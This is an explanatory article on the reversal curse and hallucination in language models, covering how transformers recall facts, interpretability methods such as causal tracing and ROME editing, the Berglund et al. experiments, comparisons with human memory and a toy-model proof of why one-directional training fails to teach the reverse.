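# The reversal curse and hallucination in language models, and how far their mechanisms are understood

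## How a language model recalls a fact, and what would explain an error

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Given a passage, it computes a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that could come next, and a chat assistant composes its answers by repeating that step. Training enables the model to state many facts that nobody entered by hand, but it also leaves two well-known faults. A model whose training text gave a fact in only one order often cannot state it in the other, which researchers call the reversal curse. Language models also regularly give fluent, confident answers that are false or unsupported. This is usually called hallucination, although some researchers prefer the term confabulation.

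Reversal-curse errors and hallucinations are easy to produce, but explaining a particular one is much harder. People in the field often say that nobody understands these systems. Whether that is fair depends on how much researchers know about how a model computes a correct answer, and on what an explanation of a wrong answer must include.

### From a question to a word

Language models have often named Mary Lee Pfeiffer when asked "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" but failed to name Tom Cruise when asked who her son is.

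The software first splits the question into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The tokens might be "Who", "is", "Tom", "Cruise", "'s", "mother" and "?", though the split varies between models. GPT-2 and GPT-J, two older open models used in much of the research on recall, have a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. Each token has its own vector, a long list of numbers, and these vectors enter a stack of layers. GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2, has 48 layers, and GPT-J has 28. This layered design is called the transformer, and most language models use it.

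Every layer works out two updates at each position in the text and adds them to the vector already there. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the step from layer $l-1$ to layer $l$ at position $i$ as

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

where $h$ is the running vector, $a$ the output of the layer's attention heads and $m$ the output of its MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron). Researchers call the running vector the residual stream. Since components only ever add to it, the final vector is a plain sum, and one can ask how much each component put in. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, count this among the properties that make transformers open to analysis at all.

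An attention head moves information between positions. It multiplies the vector at the current position by one matrix to get a "query", and the vectors at the current and all earlier positions by two more matrices to get "keys" and "values". It scores how well the query matches each key, then scales and normalises the scores into weights that add up to one. The head then adds the weighted sum of the values to the vector at the current position. An MLP layer works on one position at a time. It expands the vector into a wider space, applies a nonlinear function, and projects the result back.

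Attention heads can draw only on the current and earlier positions, so the vector at "Cruise" cannot depend on the word "mother", which comes later. The model therefore computes whatever it does about Tom Cruise at that position without information about which fact is needed.

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits $z$ into probabilities, $p_k = e^{z_k} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, and the software either takes the most probable token or draws one at random according to the probabilities. If the token is "Mary", the software appends it to the text and runs the model again to get "Lee". The probabilities always sum to one, so the software can always select a token, even when the parameters hold no information about the person.

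### What a training step changes

The parameters, the entries of all those matrices, start out as random numbers. In training, the model predicts the next token at each position in a passage, and the passage itself supplies the right answer. Suppose a web page contains the sentence "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer", and after "is" the model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.02. The loss, which training is designed to lower, is the negative logarithm of that probability, here about 3.9.

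The gradient is a list with one number per parameter: how fast the loss would rise if that parameter rose slightly. For the logits it has a simple form, $p_k - 1$ for the token that did come next and $p_k$ for every other token. So the training step pushes the logit of "Mary" up with a strength of 0.98 and pushes each rival down in proportion to the probability it had. The chain rule of calculus carries these pushes back through the layers, and each parameter $\theta$ takes a small step against its own derivative,

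$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta}$$

where $L$ is the loss and $\eta$ the step size. (In practice the software averages over many passages and rescales the steps.) A large model goes through this prediction task trillions of times, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*.

At that position, the loss measured only the probability of "Mary". The training step changed a huge number of parameters by tiny amounts rather than creating a separate entry for the fact, and the same parameters help process all other sentences. Researchers therefore need experiments to find out where a model stores a fact.

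### Tools for looking inside

Researchers who have a model's files can read every parameter and record every activation, the numbers the model computes on a particular input. As Quanta Magazine points out, having these numbers is not enough to explain the model, because they are of little use for predicting how it will respond to a new prompt. Most of the research relies on a few methods that go beyond reading the numbers.

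A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read one piece of information from a model's activations, such as whether the vector at "Cruise" represents an actor or a politician. Probes take little compute, but a good score shows only that the information is present, and the model may not use it. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (Naseem, 2026) lists this as the main limitation of probes. The logit lens is a related method that needs no training. It applies the model's own output step to a vector from a middle layer, as if the computation had stopped there, and shows which tokens that vector already makes likely.

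In ablation, or knockout, researchers set a component's output to zero and measure the effect on the answer. This gives causal evidence, but it can make a component that matters in normal operation look dispensable, because other components sometimes change their behaviour and take over the missing function.

Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another. *Relation Before Entity* (Agarwal, 2026) gives an example in which a researcher runs a model on a prompt about the capital of Japan and saves the vector at the last token, at a chosen layer. The researcher then runs the model on the same prompt about France and replaces the vector at that token and layer with the saved one. If the output changes from "Paris" to "Tokyo", the saved vector carried whatever distinguishes the two countries, and the model used it.

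Single neurons make poor units for such experiments because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in the space of activations that each correspond to one concept. To find candidates, they train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild the model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary. They name each direction after the texts that activate it. Barez and colleagues warn that many of the resulting features may play no causal role or may be illusory, so researchers still need to test a feature by intervening on it. When interventions show that a small set of components or features produces a behaviour, researchers call the set a circuit.

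### The three-step account

Two studies from 2022 and 2023 used these tools to build the account of factual recall that later work still starts from. On this account, a model answers the Tom Cruise question in three steps. First, early MLP layers add facts about him to the vector at "Cruise", the last token of the name. Second, attention carries the relation, "mother", to the final position. Third, attention heads in the upper layers use the relation to extract the matching attribute, "Mary", from the vector at "Cruise".

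The first of the two studies, by Meng and colleagues, introduced a form of patching called causal tracing. They ran GPT-2 XL on a statement such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completes with "Seattle". They then ran it again with random noise added to the tokens of the subject, which usually makes the model's answer wrong. In a third run, they kept the noise but restored one internal vector to its clean value. Over 1,000 statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the vector at the last subject token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, the contribution of the MLP layers peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

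They then tried to rewrite facts at the place they had found. Their method, ROME, treats one matrix in an MLP layer as a store of key–value pairs that takes in a vector $k$ for the subject and returns a vector $v$ holding its properties. ROME makes the smallest change to the matrix that maps $k$ to a new $v$, so that the model places the Space Needle in Paris, for example. On 7,500 false statements, the edited GPT-2 XL preferred the new answer to the true one almost every time, and it did so on 96.4% of paraphrases. For similar subjects, it still favoured the right answer in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before any edit and 40.4% after ordinary fine-tuning. Each edit works in only one direction, so changing a fact in both orders takes two edits. They list this as a limitation, and it bears directly on the reversal curse.

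Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, worked out the order of events. They stopped the final position from attending to chosen words, a few layers at a time. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle-to-upper layers reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words, which express the relation, reduced it by 35% to 45%, with the largest drop at earlier layers. To study the enrichment step, they applied the logit lens to the last subject token and found that close to half of the top 50 tokens this gave were terms from Wikipedia passages about the subject. Zeroing the early MLP layers in GPT-2 reduced that share by about 88%, and zeroing attention reduced it by less than 30%.

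The evidence for extraction is weaker. In 68.2% of GPT-2's queries, at least one attention update to the final position had the eventual answer as its top token. In those cases, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, so the attention heads were extracting it, not just passing it along. In nearly a third of the queries, attention showed no visible extraction, though MLP layers seem to extract the answer in some of these.

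### How later work has changed the picture

Popovič and Färber still called this the canonical picture in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026), but they listed several refinements, and others have appeared since. On the whole, the order of the steps has held up better than the claims about where the facts are.

Agarwal tested the order on four newer models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, with prompts on topics such as capitals, past tenses and chemical symbols. Patching the last token could change which relation the model applied 10 to 16 layers earlier than it could change which entity the answer was about. The information about the entity was already present at the entity's own token, where patching worked in 90% to 100% of cases in the early layers. Patching at the last token worked in about 2.4% of cases in those layers, and in the late layers the pattern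 reversed. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also reports that causal tracing found the familiar pair of sites, an early one in the MLP layers and a late one in attention, in all four models it examined.

The location of the facts is less certain. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated the tracing on GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek models and found that in the Qwen-based ones the earliest attention layers contribute more to recall than the MLP layers do. Restoring those attention layers had a large effect, but severing them initially had almost none. The researchers attributed this difference to a weak severing method, and a harsher knockout agreed with the restoration result. The finding therefore depends somewhat on the intervention used. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), causal tracing placed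 the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris at layer 12, 16 or 20 depending on the prompt's wording. This example covers only one fact, but it complicates attempts to assign facts to particular layers.

*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, by Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), is the most direct challenge to the view that facts sit in specific MLP layers, which they call "simplistic and misleading". For 2,000 prompts each in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, they searched for an irreducible set of layers that could still produce the right answer from the subject's vector when the remaining layers were filled with activations from a different subject. The sets averaged about six layers in Llama and eight in Qwen, counting the initial embedding, and often had gaps. In roughly 80% of cases, the search also found a second set of layers that could produce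 the right answer, usually deeper in the network. They acknowledge that it is unclear whether a model ever uses this second set without intervention.

The third step also needs correcting. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, studied Pythia-2.8b, a small open model, and found several mechanisms that contribute to the answer rather than a single extraction. Some heads read the subject and raise the logits of things associated with it, whatever the prompt is about. For Michael Jordan, they raise "basketball" even when the prompt concerns his country. Other heads read the relation and, in that case, raise the logits of many countries, whoever the subject is. A third group does both, and the MLP layers further raise answers of the right type. Each contribution is often too weak or too unspecific to determine the answer alone, but the correct token gets the highest logit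 because all of them raise it. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) describes something similar for facts that change with time, such as who holds an office. A date in the prompt acts along two parallel routes, one through the subject's vector and one straight to the final position, and the effects add up.

If recall is a sum, it could fail in several ways. The subject's vector may contain few facts, or the relation's heads may add so much weight to a common answer that the subject's heads cannot outweigh it. These explanations are hypotheses. Both Geva and colleagues and Hochman and colleagues kept only the queries that the model answered correctly, so they describe successful recall, mostly in fill-in-the-blank sentences with a one-token answer.

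### What would count as explaining an error

Suppose a model is asked who Tom Cruise's mother is and answers "Susan" instead of "Mary". One kind of explanation covers why training made an error like this likely. Perhaps the fact was rare in the training text, or appeared mostly in a form unlike the question. The other kind, a mechanistic explanation, identifies which components produced "Susan" in this case, and how. For example, attention heads that read from "mother" might have raised the scores of a dozen women's names, while the heads that read from "Cruise" added too little to the score of "Mary".

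Explaining an error by the model's training is compatible with explaining it by the model's components, and neither explanation can replace the other. An account of training can give the error rate for a whole class of questions without describing what happens inside the model, while a list of components can show exactly how the model produced one answer but not why training built them that way. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw a related distinction between causal-mechanistic explanations, which trace the steps from cause to result, and explanations by correlation, purpose or general law. Explanations from training often look like general laws, but they can also be causal, since researchers can change the training data and see whether the error rate changes.

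A mechanistic explanation can be good in one respect and bad in another, so it makes sense to put four tests to it separately:

1. It locates the components that produce the error.
2. Intervention confirms their role: changing them changes the error as the explanation implies, and comparable changes elsewhere do not.
3. It predicts new cases, so that researchers can tell in advance which other questions the model will get wrong.
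4. It guides a repair that removes the error and leaves other answers alone.

A probe can suggest where a fact is stored without passing the second test, because the model may not use the information the probe reads. Passing the second test does not rule out other explanations either. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports that many incompatible explanations of the same behaviour, positing different algorithms, can fit the outputs and pass causal checks.

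This is one reason the third test matters. In the companion paper *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish how well an explanation fits the data it was built on from how well it fits unseen data, much as engineers keep a test set apart from the training set. Someone can usually adjust an explanation of a known error until it fits, but can't do the same with a list of errors the model has yet to make.

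The fourth test is more independent of the first than one would expect. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) took 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly, used causal tracing to measure how strongly each layer was involved in each fact, and then edited the facts with ROME at various layers. Edits did not work best at the layers tracing picked out, though they should have if tracing shows where a fact is. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in how well an edit worked, and adding the tracing result raised that to 94.8%. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between the tracing result and edit success was slightly negative, and edits succeeded even for facts that tracing placed in other layers.

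So a successful edit is only weak evidence that the fact is stored where the edit was made, and an edit may fail even where the fact is stored. As a possible reason, Hochman and colleagues suggest that if recall requires several transformations, an edit can succeed by changing any one of them, whether or not the fact is stored there.

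## What the reversal curse is

Ordinary training has much the same limitation as ROME, which can rewrite a fact in only one direction at a time. A model trained on the sentence "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space" may correctly answer "Who was Valentina Tereshkova?" but fail on "Who was the first woman to travel to space?" Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named this failure in *The Reversal Curse*. Tereshkova is probably too famous for models to fail on this example, because the fact appears on the web many times in both orders.

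### The definition

Suppose a model trains on sentences of the form "name is description". A question that gives the name and asks for the description follows the order of the training text, so it is a direct question. One that gives the description and asks for the name is a reverse question. (If the training text put the description first, the labels swap.) The definition concerns the probability that the trained model assigns to the name $n$ when its prompt contains the description $d$:

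$$P(n \mid d) \le P(n_r \mid d)$$

where $n_r$ is a random name.

Under the reversal curse, the model finds the right name no more probable than names unrelated to the description. This is a stronger claim than that the model gets reverse questions wrong, since a model could learn something about the reverse and still answer wrongly. For example, training could make the right name a thousand times more probable but still less probable than a more common name.

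If A is identical to B, then B is identical to A. This alone doesn't show that a language model trained on "A is B" should also learn "B is A", because models learn to predict what people write. Berglund and colleagues add a statistical argument. Writers vary their word order, often within one document, so a text collection that contains "A is B" is more likely to contain "B is A" as well. A good predictor of text would therefore give "B is A" a higher probability after training on "A is B".

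Nothing in the training text favours a random name over the right one, even if thirty sentences in the same order could be evidence that the reversed sentence never occurs. The test prompt already contains the description, so the model only has to predict which name comes next.

### Three experiments

The first experiment used invented celebrities, so that the facts could not have been in the model's earlier training data. Berglund and colleagues had GPT-4 generate names and descriptions, such as Daphne Barrington, director of "A Journey Through Time", and paired them at random. One subset of the training text always put the name first and another always put the description first. A third gave each fact in both orders, in separate documents, to help the model learn that facts can appear either way round. Each subset had 30 facts, each paraphrased 30 times in every order used. The researchers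 then fine-tuned GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, by continuing its training on this text. They tested it on each fact with ten wordings that were not in the training text.

The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, learned the facts well enough in the trained direction. For facts with the description first, it produced the right name 96.7% of the time. For facts with the name first, it produced the right description 50.0% of the time. This score is lower partly because a long description is harder to match exactly than a name. On reverse questions, it scored 0.1% for the description-first facts and 0.0% for the name-first facts. Guessing at random among the 30 names in a subset would have scored 3.3%.

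An accuracy of zero does not establish the curse as defined, so the researchers also compared probabilities. They trained three copies of each of four sizes of GPT-3 on the name-first facts. For each of the 12 models, they compared the log-probability of the right name with that of a randomly chosen wrong one, averaged over the ten wordings. They found no significant difference in any model with either of two statistical tests. The right name was somewhat less probable on average in 11 of the models, but this is weak evidence of a real difference because the models all share the same 30 facts.

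However, the comparison has limited statistical power. In one of the 6.7-billion-parameter models, the random names were about 2.6 times as probable as the correct ones, and even this gap was not significant (p = 0.07). A small rise in the probability of the correct name could therefore have gone undetected. The data do rule out learning comparable to that in the trained direction.

Berglund and colleagues then tried to eliminate the effect. They varied the step size and the number of examples per training step, and repeated the test on Llama-7b, an open model from Meta. They also enlarged the dataset to 40,000 documents, with 100 facts per subset and 100 paraphrases of each. The smallest GPT-3, trained on this larger set, named the right person 99.9% of the time for description-first facts but scored 0.0% on reverse questions of both kinds.

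The second experiment produced the Tom Cruise example and the best-known numbers. The researchers took the 1,000 most popular celebrities on the film database IMDb and asked GPT-4 for their parents. It succeeded 79% of the time, giving 1,573 parent-child pairs. They then asked GPT-4 to name a child of each parent, and it named the celebrity for only 33% of the pairs. Even this figure is generous, because they asked each question ten times and counted a single right answer as a success.

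This is an indirect test of the reversal curse. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4's training text contained, so the claim that it usually mentioned the celebrity before the parent is only a reasonable guess. The test also included only pairs for which GPT-4 had already named the parent, which would produce some gap even if order had no effect. And OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 to avoid revealing information about private individuals, which could make it less likely to answer questions about a celebrity's mother. To check this, the researchers ran the same pairs through the original Llama models, which had no such training. All of them were much better at naming the parent than the child, so privacy training is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

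The third experiment found the reversal curse in instructions as well as in descriptions of people. The researchers trained some Llama models on sentences like "Answer *question* with *answer*", and others on sentences like "Answer with *answer* when you see *question*". Each dataset had 1,100 questions. For 1,000 of them, the training text also included the question followed by its answer, so that the models could learn what the instructions meant. The remaining 100 were the test. Accuracy on these was above 80% when the instructions put the question first, but below 7% when they put the answer first. The researchers attributed even the correct answers in the second case to chance, since a model can sometimes give the right answer by repeating a related one from training.

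### Evidence from other methods

Models normally acquire their knowledge during initial training, not through fine-tuning on a few thousand short sentences. Two other groups found the same asymmetry in 2023 using different methods, and both findings are relevant to that stage.

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, estimated, without retraining the model, how much adding one passage to the training text would change the probability of a given output. They studied models of up to 52 billion parameters. For the sentence "The first President of the United States was George Washington", the most influential passages consistently mentioned the office before the name.

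To test this, they made up a sentence about Zorald Pfaff, first President of the Republic of Astrobia, and measured how much various rewordings influenced the model's probability of completing it with his name. Rewordings that kept the office before the name had consistently high influence, and those that put the name first had much less. Deleting the office from a name-first sentence did not reduce its influence further, so the name-first sentence apparently made the string "Zorald Pfaff" a little more likely in general and taught the model nothing about his office.

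The same thing happened with translation. For a query that goes from English to Mandarin, the most influential passages were mostly English sentences followed by their Mandarin translations. Grosse and colleagues report that swapping the two languages reduced the influence of these passages at least tenfold. In the one example they print in full, the drop is smaller, from 0.116 to 0.030. The Mandarin text alone scored 0.020, however, so little of the remaining influence can have come from the pairing. Grosse and colleagues caution that influence functions approximate the effect of small changes around the final parameters, and that a model might still learn during a full training run to generalise across word orders in ways the method doesn't detect.

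Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, removed that doubt for small models by training them from scratch. The training text consisted of biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography began with the person's name and gave their birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and place of work. Allen-Zhu and Li then trained the models on reverse questions and their answers for half of the people, and tested them on the other half. This is a fairer test than fine-tuning on facts alone, because the models had practised this kind of question tens of thousands of times.

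Accuracy on the other half was close to zero. It stayed close to zero when each person had five differently worded biographies with the sentences shuffled, and when the question listed all six attributes and asked only for a first name. Datasets up to 50 times larger and models 5.5 times larger made no difference. Accuracy improved only when the biographies gave some of the attributes before the name, which meant the questions were no longer reverse questions.

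Allen-Zhu and Li also tested GPT-4 on *Pride and Prejudice*. Given a sentence from the novel, the model produced the next one 65.9% of the time and the previous one 0.8% of the time. They offer this only as an illustration, since they could not control what GPT-4 had read.

More recent models behave the same way under this kind of training. In *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen-3.5, a small open model built for reasoning, on parent-child pairs presented in one order. It correctly answered 99% to 100% of direct questions and 1% to 3% of reverse ones. An older model, Llama 3.1, reached 15.9% on reverse questions in one version of the task, so the failure is not always total.

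### Facts in the prompt

The reversal curse affects facts that a model has to recall from its parameters. When Berglund and colleagues put "A is B" in GPT-3's prompt, along with three worked examples of the task, and asked for the reverse, every size of the model scored 100% on both kinds of fact, except for one score of 96.7% for the smallest. The same models had failed completely to reverse these statements after being trained on them, so the failure cannot come from an inability to recognize that the two statements are equivalent. Jeon and colleagues point out that this also limits what can be learned from a model that reasons step by step before answering, because written reasoning helps a model use evidence in its context but does not guarantee that it can retrieve the fact.

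Sometimes, though, a model can reason around the problem. Allen-Zhu and Li found that GPT-4 could identify the Bible verse before a given one by writing down the given verse's number, subtracting one, and recalling the verse with the resulting number. This works because web pages print verse numbers both before and after the text, so the model never has to recall a verse directly from the one that follows it.

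Even when a fact is in the prompt, models may not handle every kind of reversal. In *Analysis of Inverse Relation Directionality in Large Language Models*, Efeoglu and Paschke (2026) gave five open models of up to 8 billion parameters a sentence about two people or things and asked for the relation from one to the other. The options were the correct relation, its inverse and an unrelated one. On one part of the data, scores in one direction ranged from 0.9% to 37.7%, on a measure that gives every relation equal weight. In the other direction, Llama 3.1 scored 67.3% and Mistral-7B scored 2.0%.

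This may be partly due to the wording. For a sentence about Niels Bohr and his son Aage, the expected answer for the relation "from Aage to Niels Bohr" is "child", but a reader could just as well answer "father". The models also had to label a relation, whereas GPT-3 only had to repeat a name from its prompt. The results cast doubt on whether small models handle direction reliably in general, but they do not undermine the finding that models can restate a simple fact the other way round.

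### Which reversals are valid

The shorthand "A is B" and "B is A" is misleading if taken literally. "The sky is blue" does not imply that blue is the sky, so a model would be right not to infer it. Even when a fact has an inverse, swapping the names is often not enough to produce it. For example, swapping the names in "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" would make Tom Cruise her mother. The relation also has to change from "mother" to "child".

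Efeoglu and Paschke state the general rule. The inverse $R^{-1}$ of a relation $R$ is the relation that holds between $x$ and $y$ exactly when $R$ holds between $y$ and $x$:

$$R^{-1}xy \iff Ryx$$

Swapping the names correctly reverses a statement only for the few relations that are their own inverse, such as "is married to". Jeon and colleagues therefore define success as predicting A from B under the appropriate inverse relation. A test that only swaps the names may instead measure whether a model reverses relations it shouldn't.

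Even when a relation has a valid inverse, the reversed question may have several right answers. Mary Lee Pfeiffer could have several children, and thousands of people share a birthday. If a description fits many people, even a perfect model would give each of them a low probability, and a wrong answer would be weak evidence of the reversal curse. Berglund and colleagues avoided this problem in their first experiment by writing descriptions meant to fit only one person. They could not avoid it in the second, so they asked for any child and sampled ten answers, in case GPT-4 named a sibling first. Some questions in Allen-Zhu and Li's test, such as who was born on a certain date, also have several right answers. The researchers argue that a model capable of reversal would still get some of them right, and scores were also near zero on the questions that list all six attributes.

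*Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) found that the reversal curse is not caused by a model's failure to learn that relations such as "mother of" and "child of" are inverses. The paper used controlled data instead of web text to separate this explanation from the effect of word order. When the training data presented facts in both orders, accuracy on direct and reverse questions became nearly identical.

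### Inference without an answer

Berglund and colleagues acknowledge that a model might have inferred "B is A" in some sense and still not output it when asked, because the model predicts what a person would write. Comparing the probabilities it assigns to different names would reveal even a slight preference for the right one, but can't detect information that doesn't affect the output.

Another way to look for such information is to change the form of the question. In *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned six chat models on the same invented celebrities. They then asked each question twice, once with a free answer and once with four options, where guessing gives 25%. The ranges below cover all six models. Free answers are scored by how many words of the right answer they contain, so a few percent can come from common words.

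| Order in training | Question gives | Free answer | Four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | name | 91.5–97.4% | 65.3–74.7% |
| Name first | description | 0.3–3.9% | 64.8–78.3% |
| Description first | name | 4.9–11.1% | 24.2–28.2% |
| Description first | description | 84.6–94.2% | 22.3–31.4% |

In the second row, models that almost never produced the right name could pick it out about 70% of the time. Lin and colleagues take this as a counterexample to the claim that models cannot grasp that A and B are equivalent, and conclude that the curse is more likely a problem with backward recall.

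Their data suggest how models could get these answers without backward recall. Given four names, a model can go from name to description, as it learned them, and choose the name whose description matches the question. When the researchers asked the models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing, the fact began with a name in 82% to 97% of cases, even though the question had given a description. The bottom row of the table also fits this explanation. Models that had learned the description first could produce the right name when they saw no options, but did little better than guessing when they saw the options, presumably because they started from the names and had never learned to go from name to description. One of these models, for example, credited a symphony to the wrong composer on the list and then chose him.

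So the multiple-choice results weaken one interpretation of the reversal curse but don't change its definition. The models can use the fact to answer a question about the description if the name is supplied, but they are still no more likely to produce the name when they see only the description.

### Backward recall in people

People also find it harder to recall things backwards. Most can recite the alphabet much faster forwards than in reverse, and Berglund and colleagues cite psychological studies that found the same for other memorised sequences. But they know of no human effect as stark as the one they report in language models, where learning in one direction gives no ability at all in the other.

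Older experiments on memory for word pairs support them. People who learn to say B when they see A can usually also recall A when they see B, according to Chartier and Fagot (2022), in *Simultaneous learning of directional and non-directional stimulus relations in baboons (Papio papio)*, although psychologists have debated whether the two directions are equally strong. More recently, Belardi, Pedrett and colleagues (2021) had 79 German speakers learn 48 Finnish words for *Spacing, Feedback, and Testing Boost Vocabulary Learning in a Web Application*. Each participant practised half of the words from German to Finnish and half from Finnish to German, then took a test on all of them in both directions two days later. Those who had spread their practice over four sessions translated 77.2% correctly on average. If people could recall a pair only in the direction they had practised, that average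 could not have passed 50%.

The vocabulary study has a weakness as a comparison, because some practice trials showed both words on the screen together, so a learner could have studied the pair in either order. In *Humans exhibit associative symmetry in the absence of backward training*, Navarro and Wasserman (2025) designed a task to rule this out. Participants saw one picture, waited a second after it disappeared, and then chose which of two others went with it. Reversing a learned pair sometimes led to the wrong choice. For example, pattern P was right after object O, but O was wrong after P. A person who learned strictly in one direction would have no special trouble with these trials. Participants got 58% of them right, compared with 75% of trials where reversal could do no harm, and 18 of the 20 participants showed a difference in this direction. Pigeons showed no such difference in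 an earlier version of the task.

People seem to form the reverse association even when doing so loses them points. In the brain imaging study *Brain areas for reversible symbolic reference*, people who had learned to expect B after A showed surprise responses to wrong pairings in both orders, while monkeys showed them only in the learned order.

However, these last two experiments tested recognition, and models also do well when the right answer is among the options they see. Free recall is the closer comparison, and people can also do better in one direction than the other on that kind of task. *CLAD*, a paper on word associations, mentions a study in which 69% of people answered "bird" to "canary", but only 6% answered "canary" to "bird". People were asked for the first word that came to mind, and many words could follow "bird", so the low figure does not mean they had forgotten that canaries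 are birds. In GPT-3's case, each description had only one right name, and training had made that name no more likely than any other.

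## Why learning a fact in one direction does not teach the other

A training step on "Alice's husband is Bob" makes "Bob" more probable after "Alice's husband is". The loss doesn't include the probability of "Alice" after "Bob's wife is", so the gradient doesn't favor changes that would improve that prediction. Berglund and colleagues, who named the reversal curse, offered this as a possible explanation for it. They called the gradient "myopic" because it depends on predicting B from A, not on whether the model will ever have to predict A from B.

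This argument is incomplete, because training steps often improve predictions that the loss did not measure. That is how a model trained on one wording of a fact can answer a question that uses another. A step on "Alice's husband is Bob" could also improve the reverse prediction if both predictions used the same parameters and the same change to them helped both. Tracking every weight in a very small model shows why this need not happen.

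### Two couples in a one-layer model

Suppose a model trains on two sentences, "Alice's husband is Bob" and "Carol's husband is Dan", where each name is a single token. The model has one layer, a table of weights with a row for each input word and a column for each name it can output. A name's score is the sum of the entries in its column for the input words, ignoring "is" and "'s". The score of "Bob" after "Alice's husband is" is therefore the "Bob" entry in the "Alice" row plus the "Bob" entry in the "husband" row.

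All entries start at zero, so each of the four names has a probability of 25%. A training step on the first sentence, with a step size of 1, adds 0.75 to the Bob entry in both rows and subtracts 0.25 from the other three. The second sentence does the same for Dan in the rows for "Carol" and "husband". After one step on both sentences together, the table looks like this:

| Word read | Alice | Carol | Bob | Dan |
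|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | −0.25 | −0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| Carol | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | +0.75 |
| husband | −0.50 | −0.50 | +0.50 | +0.50 |
| Bob | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

"Alice's husband is" now gives "Bob" a score of 1.25 and a probability of 61%, and further steps bring it close to 100%. But the rows for Bob and Dan are still zero, and more training on these sentences will not change them. The gradient for a weight is the error at its output multiplied by the strength of its input, and the inputs for these rows are always zero because the model never reads a husband's name before it has to predict a name. In real text, the model would also have to predict what follows "Bob". Here that would be a full stop, so training would change Bob's row to predict punctuation, and the row would still contain nothing about Alice.

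The model is now asked for Bob's wife. The word "wife" did not occur in training, so we assume the model already treats it as the opposite of "husband", with the same entries and the signs reversed. This adds 0.5 to both women's scores and subtracts 0.5 from both men's, so Alice and Carol tie at 37% each. The model has learned that the answer should be one of the wives, but not which one, and with 100 couples it would be right about once in a hundred tries.

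Adding other couples whose marriages appear in both orders would not help. Those sentences would fill in the rows for other husbands and improve the row for "wife", but leave Bob's row unchanged. In the fine-tuning experiments with invented celebrities, adding other facts in both orders did not help either.

### The proof for weights that point one way

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, turned this kind of reasoning into theorems. Their simplest model reads one token $x$ and gives the next token $y$ the score

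$$l(y \mid x) = x^\top \Theta \, y$$

where $x$ and $y$ are the tokens' vectors and $\Theta$ is a matrix of trained weights. If each vector is one-hot, meaning that it has a single 1 and is zero everywhere else, the score is one entry of the matrix, $\Theta_{ij}$. The reverse score is a different entry, $\Theta_{ji}$. Training on the pair in one order raises the first and leaves the second alone, and Zhu and colleagues call this asymmetry of the weights a core reason for the reversal curse.

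Vectors in real models overlap, so a change meant for one pair of tokens slightly affects others. To allow for this, the theorem uses random vectors. The training set contains every pair in both orders except one, which appears in one order only. With high probability, the loss on the missing reverse fact obeys

$$\frac{L^{\mathrm{rev}}(t)}{L^{\mathrm{rev}}(0)} \ge \left(\frac{L(t)}{L(0)}\right)^{\epsilon}$$

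at every time $t$, where $L$ is the training loss and $\epsilon$ can be as small as one likes if the vectors are long enough. For example, if $\epsilon$ is 0.01 and training reduces the loss to a thousandth of its starting value, the loss on the reverse fact is still at least 93% of what it was. The proof needs very long vectors, though in experiments the required length grew only with the logarithm of the vocabulary size.

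A second theorem covers a one-layer transformer trained on three-token sentences, each made of an entity, a relation and another entity. The probability of the right continuation tends to 1 for every sentence in the training set. For the missing reverse sentences, it never rises above $1/M$, the probability of guessing correctly at random from a vocabulary of $M$ tokens. The proof assumes that the weights start at zero, that every entity is one token, and that the last token read, which is the relation, does not attend to itself. The prediction therefore ends up depending only on the first entity, which makes the model a lookup table much like the one for the two couples.

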